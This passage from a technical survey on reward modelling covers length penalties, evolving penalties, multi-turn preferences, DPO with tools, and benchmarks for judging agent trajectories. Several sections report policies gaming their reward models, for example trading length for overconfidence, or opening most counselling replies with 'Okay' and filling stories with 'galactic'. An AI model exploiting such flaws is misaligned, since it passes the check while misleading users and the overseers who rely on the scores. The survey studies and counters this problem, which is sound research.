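for $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8, with four runs each. As the penalty increased, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a test of that kind would have missed the damage.

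Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Expressing doubt takes extra words, and Fein and colleagues had found that reward models chose correct answers 22.6 per cent less often on average when the answers expressed uncertainty. The experiment does not show whether overconfidence caused the factual errors or shorter answers led to both.

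Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed test set cannot show whether a correction worked, shifted the bias to another feature or removed something useful, even if the true reward is known for every test item. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to certify success. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward, at least by choosing the highest-scoring of several responses, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the resulting responses.

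#### Penalties that follow the policy

Dynalize, the method introduced in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), looks for new exploits while the policy trains. Every five training steps, a large language model examines 32 recent responses and their scores, and describes a suspicious pattern if it finds one. A smaller model checks every new response for the listed patterns, and each match lowers the response's score by 0.5. Dynalize drops a penalty once the pattern no longer appears in the sampled responses.

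They tested it on counselling conversations and short stories, with an external benchmark for each task. The table shows the benchmark scores.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training on the reward model alone produced higher reward-model scores but worse benchmark results. By the end of training, about 60 per cent of the language model's counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic".

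Starting a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when it happens across many replies, so a reward model that scores each response separately cannot represent the problem. Dynalize partly makes up for this by keeping a list of patterns outside the reward model as a memory of the policy's recent behavior.

### Preferences over conversations

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers normally collect a preference only for the reply to the last message in a conversation. If they collect one at every turn, the conversation continues with the preferred reply. Training can then treat each turn as a separate prompt, with the earlier turns as context.

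*InterMT* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of comparison for conversations. A prefix preference compares two replies that follow the same conversation history. A chain preference compares two complete conversations that began with the same question.

Prefix preferences let the score depend on history, but they do not show which history is better. Similarly, comparing episodes that all include the key cannot show whether the key is worth fetching. Suppose a travel assistant can either ask about the user's budget or recommend a hotel immediately. Comparing second replies that follow the same first reply cannot show whether asking was worthwhile, unless evaluators also judged the first reply by what it would make possible later.

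A policy trained on separate turns does not need this information, because it only chooses between replies to the same history. But it gets no credit for asking a question that improves a later answer. Chain preferences can supply that credit, though evaluators have to read more for each comparison, and the two conversations they compare may differ because of what the users said.

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) gives a simulated example of the conflict. One language model played the user for five turns and rated each reply, and another judged whether the whole conversation had satisfied the user. Optimising single replies could make the conversation worse, because replies that seemed acceptable on their own led to harm over the five turns. Using the final judgment to choose a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each type of user gave better overall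 results than a fixed balance.

Training a policy over several turns does not by itself prevent it from exploiting the reward model. Baldo and colleagues also trained their policy in conversations with a simulated user. Reward hacking persisted, and the evolving penalties still improved the results.

#### DPO with users and tools

The telescoping step in DPO requires each action to determine the next state. This is true when the language model writes every token, but not when a user replies or a tool returns a result. The policy's choice then reflects the average value over the possible replies, while the conversation continues from the one that arrived. The actual and average values don't cancel, so their difference remains in the sum.

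For example, an agent might send the same search query in two conversations and get a useful page in one and an error in the other. If the first conversation wins the comparison, ordinary DPO attributes the whole win to differences in the agent's tokens, although some of the win was luck. Ordinary DPO also requires the two conversations to start in the same state and run to the end. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists several adaptations of preference optimisation for multi-turn tasks, including DMPO, M-DPO and M-KTO.

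The state in such tasks is usually the transcript. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the state as every user message and agent reply so far, and allows rewards for outcomes such as a purchase or a resolved complaint.

### Judging the trajectories of agents

An agent's transcript also contains tool calls and their results. *ToolRM* (2025) splits such transcripts into single responses, each with its preceding context, and builds 30,000 preference pairs from these responses. The pairs have the same limitation as prefix preferences. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) checks whole sequences of tool calls, including whether an agent chose the right tools and respected the dependencies between them. If the correct order is known in advance, a program can check the agent's calls against it without a learned reward.

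*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of complete trajectories of 2 to 64 turns. It covers planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and tasks where the tools are useless or missing. Many of the worse trajectories differ from good ones by a small edit, so length and formatting do not reveal which trajectory is better.

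The researchers tested reward models that score each trajectory separately and language models that compare two trajectories directly. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly; random guessing would give 50%. The average covers all seven parts of the benchmark.

| Evaluator | Type | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
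| Qwen-Plus | Compares pairs | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 70.0 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scores each | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 | Compares pairs | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Scores each | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 66.5 |

Qwen-Plus had the best average of all the evaluators, but the top averages were close. The hard planning category has only 73 pairs, so its standard error is about 6 points. The large gap on safety is less likely to be due to chance. Newer judges may do better.

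The reference answers came from panels of language models. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs, and their agreement was good (kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their agreement shows that the questions have reasonably clear answers, but not how often the panels were right.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for models that compare pairs, probably because their input has to include both trajectories. Scoring each trajectory separately halves the input but removes the direct comparison.

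Wang and colleagues identified several recurring mistakes:

- *Outdated instructions.* If a user changed the request midway, weak judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan.
- *Effort bias.* Judges preferred unnecessary tool calls to a direct answer. This resembles length bias, with actions in place of words.
- *Superficial recovery.* Judges rewarded an agent for retrying after an error, even if it repeated exactly the same failed call.
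- *Credit for earlier good behaviour.* Judges overlooked an unsafe action at the end of a long series of helpful turns.

Summing turn scores would produce the last of these mistakes. If nine helpful turns earn 1 each and a violation subtracts 5, the total is still 4. The benchmark's safety labels instead depend on the worst unsafe episode, much as the robustness of "always safe" depends on the lowest value in a trajectory.

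### When old context disappears

The transcript of a long task can exceed the amount of text a language model can read at once. The system then has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. The state no longer contains the full history, so a reward that was Markov over the transcript can become history-dependent again. If the system uses a summary, the summary is the memory state and the process that writes it is the update rule.

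Suppose a user tells an agent not to book flights before 9 a.m., the summary later omits this, and the agent books a 7 a.m. flight. A reward model that reads only the shortened context cannot distinguish this booking from one for a user who had no such restriction. If evaluators saw the full conversation, their answers will look inconsistent when paired with the shortened context, as in the earlier comparisons of clips with an unknown starting memory.

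Giving the reward model the full transcript fixes only the score. The agent still cannot tell which users object to early flights, so it may learn to avoid early flights for everyone. The agent and the reward model both need the restriction in their input, for example in a list of current instructions that the system keeps outside the summary and updates when the user changes their mind.

The earlier test with edited histories also works here, as long as both versions are shortened by the same procedure. If the instruction changes from "no flights before 9" to "any time is fine", the score for the 7 a.m. booking should rise. If the score doesn't rise, comparing the two shortened contexts shows whether the summary lost the instruction or the reward model failed to respond to it.
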